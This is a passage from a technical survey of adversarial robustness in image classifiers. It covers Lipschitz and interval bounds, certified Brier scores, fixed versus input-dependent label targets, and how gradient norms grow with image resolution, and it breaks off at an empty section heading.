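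Depth makes this worse. Stack k hidden layers with the same weights divided by √2, and clip the output to lie between 0 and 1. Each weight matrix now preserves Euclidean distance, and ReLU never increases it. The input moves by at most √2 ε in Euclidean length and the output weights have length 1/√2, so the output moves by at most ε at any depth. But each hidden layer has row sums of √2, so the product is 2^{k/2}. For R = 0.04 and ε = 8/255, the true limit on the output's movement gives R_ε ≤ 0.054, while the product gives these bounds:

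| Hidden layers | Product of layer norms | Bound on M | Bound on R_ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 22.6 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.004 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,045 |

From ten hidden layers onwards, the bound exceeds the ceiling of 1 and adds no information.

Finlay and colleagues calculated products between 10¹² and 10²³ for image networks with 9 to 34 layers. In their undefended 34-layer ResNeXt, the largest output gradient they found on the CIFAR-10 test images had a norm of 13.70 for Euclidean input changes. The largest gradient in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot replace L in a guarantee. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that it can be a gross underestimate, because the Lipschitz constant is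 the maximum gradient norm over the whole input space.

Euclidean layer norms would remove the growth with depth in the example, but they loosen the bound at the input. The box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image extends to a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image. For a network that never increases Euclidean distances, the bound on M is then 1.74, which is uninformative because two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart. At radius 2/255 the bound is 0.43, which is informative.

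Results for a network built this way show how much the conversion loses. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% accuracy on unchanged images and a proved accuracy of 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. A Euclidean ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to cover the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255, so the proved accuracy over that box is slightly below 42.5%. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255, the network still classified 68.8% of images correctly.

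### Tighter bounds and what they cost

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that global Lipschitz constants are typically too loose to be useful and that computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares methods for estimating, bounding or computing these constants. CLEVER samples gradients and fits an extreme-value distribution to them. Its estimate is often close to the true local constant but is not a guaranteed bound. LipSDP solves a convex relaxation to get a guaranteed upper bound. LipMIP uses mixed-integer programming to compute the exact constant for ReLU networks on a bounded region.

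Faster methods generally give looser bounds. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), closed-form bounds for Euclidean distance scale better than semidefinite programs such as LipSDP but are often loose. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through the network one layer at a time. It computes which values can reach each layer from the chosen input region and uses them to narrow the possible slopes of the activation functions. For example, a ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the region has a slope of 1. The method has several variants, some faster and others more accurate.

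Interval bound propagation bounds the output directly, without using gradients. For every unit, it tracks an interval with centre μ and radius ρ. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, a layer with weights W and offset b turns these into a centre Wμ + b and a radius |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the activation function is increasing, as ReLU and the sigmoid are, the method then applies it to each end of the interval.

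In the network with two hidden units, let x = (0.5, 0.3), ε = 0.1 and the label be 0. The intervals for the hidden units have centres 0.8 and 0.2 and radii of 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. Interval propagation then gives an output range of 0.1 to 0.5, but f equals x₂ throughout this box, so its true range is 0.2 to 0.4. The squared error starts at 0.09 and can rise to 0.16, while interval propagation guarantees only a bound of 0.25 because it does not account for both hidden units depending on the same x₁.

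With several outputs, intervals give a squared-error bound in one step. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, proves an inequality for the squared distance between a network's internal features and those of another network. Putting the outputs and a one-hot label in their place gives

worst squared error ≤ the sum over k of max{(l_k − y_k)², (u_k − y_k)²},

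where l_k and u_k are the lower and upper limits on output k. The bound is loose when the outputs cannot all reach their worst ends together.

Methods that use more computation replace each unit's interval with linear functions of the input that bound its value from below and above, so that terms in the same input can cancel. Branch and bound tightens the result further by picking a ReLU that could be active or inactive, treating the two cases separately, and repeating until the bounds are tight enough to decide the question or time runs out. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

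Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first of 13 tools. The rules allow six hours for a set of problems, an average of 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100 images. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run with rounding errors, so a proof very close to a decision boundary may not hold for the real network.

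### How far proofs reach

Current proofs work mainly for networks trained to be easy to verify. De Palma trained such networks with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, and compared them with adversarially trained networks of the same seven-layer design. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. The results are accuracies, and the proved figures cover the first 500 test images:

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Unchanged | Under attack | Proved |
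|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | For verification | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For verification | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | For verification | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

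The adversarially trained networks withstand attacks better in every row, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about them. A bound too loose to be useful is therefore poor evidence that a network is vulnerable. At 8/255, the networks trained for verification have proven bounds close to their results under attack, but they lose 23 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged images.

Interval bounds are the loosest but work best for training, which De Palma attributes to their changing more smoothly with the network's weights than tighter bounds do. Progress in certified training has been slower than the literature suggests. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned competing methods under equal budgets and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and proved accuracy. Many older methods improved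 on their published results, and the advantage of newer ones shrank, especially at larger radii.

### Certified Brier scores

Emde and colleagues bound the top-label Brier score directly. They assume that, for each input, no allowed change alters the predicted label and the confidence in that label stays between l and u. The error is (1 − confidence)² if the prediction is right, which is largest at l, and confidence² if it is wrong, which is largest at u. The certified Brier score is the average of these worst-case errors.

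| Prediction | Confidence | Limits l and u | Error now | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.2025 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.3600 | 0.5625 |

The Brier score of these four inputs is 0.116 and the certified score is 0.204. The limits alone don't imply a smaller upper bound, although the adversary may not be able to reach them. The certified score also requires the guarantee that the predicted labels don't change. If the adversary could flip the second prediction to a wrong label with confidence 0.9, the squared error on that input would be 0.81 instead of 0.2025.

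The same limits bound the one-hot squared error. It is at most 2(1 − l)² for a correct prediction. For a wrong prediction it is at most 1 + u, because no probability exceeds u, so the squares of the wrong labels' probabilities sum to at most u. The average worst-case error over the four inputs is then at most 0.564.

In their experiments, Emde and colleagues obtained both guarantees from Gaussian smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. They used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Smoothing gives Euclidean radii, so the results carry over only partly to the ℓ∞ box. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 1.0 covers a box of radius 4.6/255, and 0.25 covers one of 1.15/255. At the Euclidean radius of 0.25, the certified Brier score was about double the score without an attack for lightly smoothed networks and less than 50% higher for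 heavily smoothed ones.

They then fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on attacks designed to raise the Brier score or the calibration error instead of cross-entropy. Among networks with close to the highest proved accuracy, the best certified Brier score fell from 0.289 to 0.194 at radius 0.5 with Brier attacks, and from 0.363 to 0.249 at radius 1.0 with calibration attacks. The gain at radius 0.05 was under 0.01, and the effects on ImageNet were marginal.

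These scores exclude every input whose label the method cannot certify. Assigning each of those inputs the maximum error of 1 gives a bound for the whole test set. At radius 1.0, the network with a score of 0.249 has a proved accuracy of at least 35%, so its top-label Brier score under attack is at most 0.35 × 0.249 + 0.65 ≈ 0.74.

### Converting to and from error rates

A bound on R_ε also bounds the adversarial error rate, the share of inputs for which some allowed change causes a wrong prediction. Let p be the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. If it predicts another label, that label has probability at least p, so the one-hot squared error is at least (1 − p)² + p², which is at least 1/2. Every input that the adversary can get misclassified has a worst-case squared error of at least 1/2, so the adversarial error rate is at most 2R_ε. For example, if R_ε is at most 0.1,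 the adversary can cause errors on at most 20% of inputs. If the classifier outputs a single probability with a cutoff at 1/2, a wrong output is at least 1/2 away from the label, so the squared error is at least 1/4 and the error rate is at most 4R_ε.

The inequality also converts published attack results into lower bounds on squared error, whatever loss the network was trained with. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list misclassifies 24.72% of attacked images, so its one-hot R_ε at 8/255 is at least 0.12.

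Certified accuracy gives only a weak upper bound on the squared error. If the true label has the highest probability p, the squares of the other probabilities sum to at most p(1 − p), so the squared error is at most (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p. With K labels, p is at least 1/K. With ten labels, the squared error can therefore be as high as 0.9 for a correct prediction and 2 for a wrong one.

Averaged over six training runs and the full CIFAR-10 test set, De Palma's networks for 8/255 have a proved accuracy of 35.05% and an accuracy under attack of 36.40%. Their average R_ε therefore lies between 0.32 and 1.61. A classifier that ignores its input and gives every label a probability of 0.1 has an R_ε of exactly 0.9, so the trained networks could do better or worse than that.

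The range is wide because proved accuracy records only which label has the highest score. Verifiers also compute how far the true label's raw score exceeds each other label's score. If that margin is at least 5 for all nine other labels throughout the box, the softmax gives the true label a probability of at least 0.943, and the squared error is at most 2(1 − 0.943)² ≈ 0.0065.

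## What the error is measured against: fixed labels, noisy labels and labels that change with the input

The adversarial risk R_ε compares the attacked output f(x + δ) with the label y of the original input. This can penalise a correct prediction, because two people may label the same blurred photograph differently, and a large enough change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. If η(x) is the true probability that an input x has label 1, the best possible prediction is f = η, but an adversary may still be able to raise its measured error.

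### Three versions of the adversarial risk

In the seen-label version, which is R_ε itself, the adversary knows y and maximises (f(x + δ) − y)². In the hidden-label version, the adversary knows η(x) but not y, and must choose one δ to maximise the average error over both labels. That average is

(f(x + δ) − η(x))² + η(x)(1 − η(x)).

No attack can raise the second term, the label noise. In the moving-target version, the target η changes with the input, so the adversary maximises (f(x + δ) − η(x + δ))².

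Whether to assume that the adversary sees the label depends on the application. Someone who alters a photograph usually knows what it shows, but someone who alters the figures in a loan application does not yet know whether the borrower will default.

Suppose x is a single number, equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, with η(x) = x and ε = 0.1. The label noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at both inputs. With the perfect predictor f = η at x = 0.7, an adversary who sees the label lowers the output to 0.6 when the label is 1, for an error of 0.16, and raises it to 0.8 when the label is 0, for an error of 0.64. The average error is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.304, which exceeds the noise by 0.094. An adversary who cannot see the label can move the output at most 0.1 from η(x), which raises the expected error by at most 0.01. If the target changes with the input, f equals it everywhere in the box, so the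 error is zero. By symmetry, the figures are the same at x = 0.3.

The table compares this predictor with two others. The first two columns of figures leave out the noise of 0.21.

| Predictor | Label seen | Label hidden | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = η | 0.094 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Flat: 0.7 within 0.1 of the upper input, 0.3 within 0.1 of the lower | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

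The perfect predictor has zero excess error only when the target changes with the input. When the adversary sees the label, the perfect predictor does worse than a classifier that always answers 0.5. The flat predictor does best against both kinds of fixed target, even though within the two boxes it gives the true probability only at the original inputs.

(If someone relabelled the changed input, the expected squared error of f = η would still rise from 0.21 to 0.24 as x fell from 0.7 to 0.6, because labels are noisier there. The moving-target version leaves out this increase, which no predictor could avoid.)

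### What label noise adds

The first-order estimate shows where the 0.094 comes from. For one output, the three versions rise by about

- 2ε E[|f − y| ‖∇f‖₁] when the adversary sees the label,
- 2ε E[|f − η| ‖∇f‖₁] when the label is hidden,
- 2ε E[|f − η| ‖∇f − ∇η‖₁] when the target moves.

For f = η, the second and third estimates are zero. The first is not, because |η − y| averages 2η(1 − η) over the two labels. In the example, the first estimate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.084, and the remaining 0.01 is the quadratic term. An adversary who sees the noisy labels can therefore raise a perfect predictor's expected squared error by an amount of order ε, while one who does not see them can raise it only by an amount of order ε².

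Let N be the average label noise and H the hidden-label excess, E[max (f(x + δ) − η(x))²]. Seeing the label can only help the adversary, and the triangle inequality limits how much it helps:

N + H ≤ R_ε ≤ (√N + √H)².

In the example these limits are 0.22 and 0.312, and R_ε is 0.304. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) uses the hidden-label version and gives a similar upper bound for other powers of the error.

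Label noise also changes which predictor is best. Suppose that x is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, again with η(x) = x and ε = 0.1, and consider the lines f(x) = 0.5 + a(x − 0.5). If the adversary cannot see the label, the best slope is a = 1, which matches η. If the adversary sees the label, the slope that minimises R_ε is about 0.08, so the classifier's output barely depends on its input. This slope gives R_ε ≈ 0.250, compared with 0.285 for a = 1.

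### The self-consistent robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that a fixed target makes models too smooth. Minimising the error against η(x) pushes the output towards η(x) at every point of the box around x. But boxes around neighbouring inputs overlap, so the output at a single point is pushed towards several different targets, and the resulting compromise is flatter than η. The true probabilities η therefore don't minimise the robust error, which Pang and colleagues consider a paradox. They propose the moving-target version instead, which they call self-consistent robust error (SCORE). The model f = η minimises this error.

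In their fixed-target error, the adversary chooses the input change δ without seeing the label, whereas in adversarial training it normally sees the label. They treat the two as the same training objective because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, but this would require the same δ to be worst for every label. In the straight-line example, the worst changes for labels 0 and 1 are in opposite directions, and the two objectives have different best slopes, 0.08 and 1.

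SCORE is hard to minimise directly, because its gradient depends on how η changes with the input, and η is unknown for real data. Pang and colleagues therefore relate it to the fixed-target error. For one output, define three average distances:

- D_fixed = E[max |f(x + δ) − η(x)|]
- D_moving = E[max |f(x + δ) − η(x + δ)|]
- C = E[max |η(x + δ) − η(x)|]

The constant C measures how much the true probability changes within the box, and it does not depend on the classifier. The triangle inequality gives

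|D_fixed − C| ≤ D_moving ≤ D_fixed + C,

and the same holds for any distance between probability vectors. For the perfect predictor in the two-input example, D_fixed and C are both 0.1 and D_moving is 0, so the lower bound is exact. For the constant 0.5, the distances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the upper bound is exact.

Squared error is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. But the average distance is at most the root-mean-square distance, so

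|D_moving − C| ≤ √H.

This extension bounds the average distance to the moving target, but not the average squared distance. Replacing all three averages in the original inequality with root-mean-square averages bounds the average squared distance too, because the triangle inequality also holds for root-mean-square averages.

The lower bound implies that once D_fixed falls below C, reducing it further raises the minimum possible D_moving. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network, a single input coordinate, two labels and a radius of 1, for which they could compute C (about 0.12 for Euclidean distance). Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. After the fixed-target error reached C, it kept falling while the moving-target error rose. They suggest that this may help explain why robust accuracy on new data often worsens late in adversarial training, but they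 don't consider the explanation conclusive.

In a related experiment, they used KL divergence, which differs from expected cross-entropy only by a constant that does not depend on the classifier. With 60,000 training pairs, the network trained on the fixed-target error did not converge to η. The network trained on SCORE did, except for a small gap that they attribute to the network's limited size. In both experiments, the training procedure had access to η.

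### A limit that more data cannot remove

How small can the hidden-label excess H be if η must be learned from n examples? Peng and Yang derive the minimax rate, which describes the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a class of problems. For squared error it is, up to constants,

ε^{2 min(β, 1)} + n^{−2β/(2β + d)},

where d is the number of coordinates and β measures the smoothness of η. For β up to 1, η changes by at most a constant times distance to the power β, and larger values also require smooth derivatives. The second term is the usual cost of learning from limited data. The first does not shrink as n grows.

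Splitting the error in two shows that H is at most twice the moving-target squared error plus twice the average of the largest squared change in η within the box. More data can reduce the first term but not the second.

The lower bound holds because f incurs error whether it varies or stays flat. If f varies by v inside a box, at least one of its values is v/2 or further from η(x). If f hardly varies, it cannot follow η from one region to the next. The flat predictor in the two-input example avoided this error because its boxes did not overlap. Peng and Yang assume that inputs fill the whole unit cube, so the boxes do overlap.

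With β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.1, so smaller attacks barely affect the rate. With 3,072 coordinates and 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.99. The theorem is therefore informative for problems with few coordinates, but not for images unless they have structure that a method can exploit.

### Squared error in place of KL divergence

Pang and colleagues also tested squared error as a training loss on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. One of their methods, TRADES, adds the loss on the unchanged input to β times the largest divergence between the outputs on the unchanged and changed inputs, where β is a weight unrelated to smoothness. For squared error with one output and β = 1, the TRADES objective is R + E[M²], where M is the output variation. Peng and Yang prove that H is between 1/5 and 2 times R + E[M²] − N, so minimising this objective also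 controls the hidden-label excess.

The results are accuracies, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| Network and method | Training loss | Unchanged images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | Squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
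| ResNet-18, TRADES | Squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| WideResNet-70-16, TRADES, 1 million generated images | KL divergence | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WideResNet-70-16, TRADES, 1 million generated images | Squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |

The ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs, and the squared-error runs on that network also capped each loss value. In the larger network, almost all of the gain was on unchanged images. The weight β probably accounts for part of that gain. In a mid-sized network trained with squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised accuracy on unchanged images from 86.64% to 88.60% and barely changed accuracy under attack.

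These experiments support squared error as a loss, but they are weak evidence for using a target that changes with the input. Both losses compared the attacked output with a fixed target and differed only in how they measured the error.

The squared-error networks were among the best on RobustBench in 2022, but models from larger training runs have since overtaken them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack by training on 300 million generated images. The leading model in Bunzel's list is 11.5 points more accurate under attack than the best squared-error network in the table. Robustness still conflicts with ordinary accuracy, since that model is 5.9 points less accurate on unchanged images than the best undefended one.

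### When the label should stay fixed

A fixed label seems the right standard for changes too small to notice, because someone who cannot see a difference between two photographs has no reason to label them differently. If η is always 0 or 1 and stays constant within each box, then y, η(x) and η(x + δ) are equal, so the three versions of the risk are the same.

Pang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They assume that the most likely label stays the same within the box, so they measure accuracy under attack in the usual way, but they object to requiring the probabilities to stay the same as well. The distinction matters more for squared error than for the error rate, because squared error depends on the probabilities themselves.

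Even the most likely label can change at a perturbation size of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people classified CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had changed to fool their best network. They estimate that people agree with the original label on about 90% of attacked images, because the attack makes that label inappropriate for the rest. Using scaling laws that extrapolate from networks of different sizes, they also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power is available.

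A classifier that agreed with people on all of these images would therefore get about 10% of them wrong by the original labels. Each mistake has a one-hot squared error of at least 1/2, so the classifier's R_ε would be at least about 0.05. This is small compared with the lower bound of 0.12 for the leading model, but it will matter more as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks fool people more often when the target network was trained to be robust. For ordinary networks, which fail under much subtler changes, the fixed label better approximates human judgment.

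Training and certifying a classifier against fixed labels can also cause errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed small input changes that altered the label people would give but not the label the model gave. Some of the models were provably robust to these changes, so they were guaranteed to keep the original label after it had become wrong. A certified upper bound on R_ε has the same weakness, because it can be low when outputs stay close to the original label, even where that label no longer fits.

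### Restricting the adversary instead of moving the target

Suggala and colleagues keep the target fixed and take the true label to be the output of a base classifier g, such as human vision. The adversary may use only changes δ that preserve this label, so that g(x + δ) = g(x). The adversarial risk is the average increase in the loss measured against g(x). An input that the model already gets wrong counts as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one.

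With this definition, robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g always picks the more likely label and the choice of classifiers is unrestricted, any classifier that minimises the standard risk plus a multiple of this adversarial risk also picks the more likely label. The result holds for the error rate, and for the logistic loss if η stays a fixed distance away from 1/2.

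The guarantee covers predicted labels but not predicted probabilities. In the two-input example, the more likely label is the same throughout each box, so the restriction never applies, and the perfect predictor f = η makes no adversarial label errors. However, its adversarial risk under squared error is 0.07. At x = 0.7, the adversary can lower its output to 0.6, which raises the squared error against g(x) = 1 from 0.09 to 0.16.

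The ordinary fixed-label definition gives the same guarantee if the more likely label never changes within ε of an input. If no rule for picking the more likely label meets this condition, giving enough weight to the adversarial error rate makes the best classifier less accurate on unchanged inputs. Suggala and colleagues illustrated this with two squares of inputs separated by a gap of width 2, where label 1 has probability 0.7 in one square and 0.3 in the other. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks had the lowest possible error rate, 30%, for ε up to 1, but could have a higher one for larger ε. Noisy labels alone did not cause a conflict here, and they do not for squared error when ε is below 1, since a predictor that outputs 0.7 in the first square and 0.3 in the second has the minimum R_ε, 0.21.

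In 2018 it was unclear whether CIFAR-10 met the margin condition at the usual radius. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that roughly a tenth of the images do not meet it.

A classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial input changes when those that alter the true label are excluded. Suggala and colleagues consider two overlapping Gaussian classes that differ in only k of d coordinates, and construct a linear classifier that also gives small weights to the other d − k. Its error rate is within 0.02 of the best possible, but its adversarial risk is at least 0.95 once ε exceeds a multiple of 1/√(d − k). The adversary needs to change only those d − k coordinates, which have no effect on the true label.

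## How large the gradient term is in deep networks

The first-order gradient term, 2ε E‖Jᵀr‖₁, adds up the sizes of d slopes, one for each input coordinate. If a typical slope has size s, the sum is about d·s, so the term stays the same for larger images only if the slopes shrink like 1/d. In a standard network before training, they shrink only like 1/√d, so the term grows like √d.

### One neuron with many inputs

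Suppose a single neuron has output w·x and d inputs of typical size 1. Standard practice is to draw its starting weights at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d, because the output then has a typical size of 1 for any d. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8/√d, so the sum of all d absolute values is ‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.8√d. The table shows how far an adversary can move the output at ε = 8/255.

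| Pixels per side (three colours) | d | ‖w‖₁ | Adversary's shift | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 44 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 88 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 177 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 354 | 11.1 | 0.03 |

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the typical weight fixed while adding inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d and showed that the rate is the same for other norms if the limit allows the same typical change per coordinate. For example, a Euclidean limit must then grow like ε√d, while ‖w‖₂ stays near 1.

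### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rate holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, under these assumptions:

- Every neuron after the input has a ReLU that is active half the time, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron. The 2 makes up for the signals that the ReLUs block.
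- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional networks satisfy it except near the edges of the image.

The slope of each raw score with respect to each coordinate then has a typical size of 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient grows like √d. Neither depends on the network's depth or layer widths.

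The proof uses the chain rule to express the slope of a score with respect to one coordinate as a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and zero otherwise. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights leaves only the squared contribution of each path. The products of two different paths average to zero because the paths separate somewhere and the weights there are uncorrelated. In each squared term, every connection contributes a factor of 1/n, which is the variance of its weight, 2/n, times the probability that the ReLU is active, 1/2.

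Suppose the network has d inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 200 neurons. Each coordinate has 500 × 200 paths to a given score, and each path contributes 1/(d × 500 × 200), so the average squared slope is 1/d. (If the score itself has no ReLU, the average is 2/d, which leaves the rate unchanged.)

Other layouts can be analysed with a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's inputs with equal probability. The probability of a path is the product of its 1/n factors, which is also the path's contribution to the average squared slope. Every walk ends at an input, so the contributions of all paths add up to 1. If every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections, the average squared slope for each is 1/d.

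This argument gives the average squared slope, which implies only that the ℓ1 norm is at most about √d on average. The norm could be smaller if a few large slopes accounted for most of the sum of squares. Results on random networks, described below, rule this out in several cases.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, in which some connections copy a signal forward unchanged, because those connections do not have random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply to these networks. The theorem also does not cover trained weights, which are correlated rather than independent.

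Average pooling, which replaces a block of neurons with their mean, is an exception to the √d rate. For a block of size a, the averaging weights are fixed at 1/a, whereas random weights would have a typical size of 1/√a, so each average-pooling layer divides the gradient by √a. If average pooling alone reduced the image to a single value per channel, the ℓ1 norm would not grow with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each type and found that those with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or strided convolutions, but less robust than the theorem implied. Training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation.

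### From cross-entropy to squared error

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the theorem for cross-entropy, but the path-counting step concerns only the raw scores z_k. For any loss, the input gradient is a weighted sum v₁∇z₁ + … + v_K∇z_K, where v_k is the rate at which the loss changes with score k. Gradients of different scores are uncorrelated at initialisation, so the ℓ1 norm of this sum is about 0.8√d‖v‖₂ when the slopes are roughly Gaussian. Changing the loss changes only v:

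- For cross-entropy, v = r, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label.
- For squared error on raw scores, as in Hui and Belkin's networks, v = 2r, where r is the scores minus the label.
- For squared error after a softmax with probabilities q_k, v_k = 2q_k(r_k − (q₁r₁ + … + q_K r_K)).

In the last two cases the weighted sum is the gradient 2Jᵀr, so the residual scales the result.

Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1. Then ‖r‖₂ is 0.95 and the squared error is 0.9. After the softmax, v is 0.2r, so the gradient of the squared error is one fifth as large as that of cross-entropy. At ε = 8/255, the estimated rise in squared error is about 0.26 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.1 for a 256 × 256 image. The actual rise cannot exceed 1.1, because the maximum squared error is 2.

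The first-order estimate leaves out a quadratic term, ε²‖∇f‖₁² for one output, which grows faster with image size than the first-order term does. If ‖∇f‖₁ grows like √d, going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies the first-order term by 8 and the quadratic term by 64. The first-order estimate therefore becomes inaccurate at a smaller radius for larger images.

### Enlarged images after training

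To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. They trained convolutional networks with cross-entropy at each size and at several strengths of adversarial training. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and spread out the filters to cover a similar part of the image at every size.

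On held-out test images, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d. The share of images whose predicted label an attack could change also rose with image size. The attack could move each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one level in an 8-bit image. Accuracy on unchanged images did not depend on image size.

Copying pixels adds no information, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm did not have to grow with image size. A network could average each block and then apply a classifier built for 32-pixel images. If that classifier's slope for a pixel is g and the block has 64 copies of the pixel, each copy has a slope of g/64, and the 64 slopes add up to g. The ℓ1 norm would then be the same at every size.

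Adversarial training reduced the growth and, when strong enough, removed it. Weak adversarial training barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then nearly the same at all four image sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32 pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) offer a possible explanation for why ordinary training leaves the gradients large. They study fully connected networks with one hidden layer and train only the first layer of weights. If the training inputs all lie in a subspace, training never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to it, as with the unused coordinates in Ma and colleagues' linear example. Images enlarged to 256 pixels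 a side span only 3,072 of 196,608 dimensions, so the weights keep their random starting values in 63/64 of the directions. If half the neurons are active, this untrained part of the weights alone gives the score's gradient an average ℓ1 norm of at least about 0.56√d.

Melamed and colleagues used the logistic loss and measured Euclidean distance, but the argument about the weights also applies to squared error. Starting from smaller weights, or adding a penalty that shrinks them, reduces the leftover part. Adversarial training could also reduce it, because attacked images lie outside the subspace. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, so the theorem does not apply directly to the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

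Real photographs gain detail as resolution rises, which could make robust classification easier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced from 256 pixels a side to smaller sizes, and found essentially the same growth. After adversarial training, however, the trade-offs were better at full than at reduced resolution, so the extra detail did help.

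*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of several designs, with and without defences, on three sets of photographs and generated images at 64 to 400 pixels a side. Attacks generally needed smaller changes at higher resolution. For an adversarially trained ResNet50 on pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵. The root-mean-square change per coordinate therefore fell by a factor of 2.4, while √d grew by a factor of 6.25. The effect was clear, but weaker than it would be if only √d changed with resolution. The paper leaves open whether the effect comes mainly from the networks or from the geometry of the data. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images had the same content at every size, which suggests that the networks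 are the main cause.

### Gradients on training data and on new data

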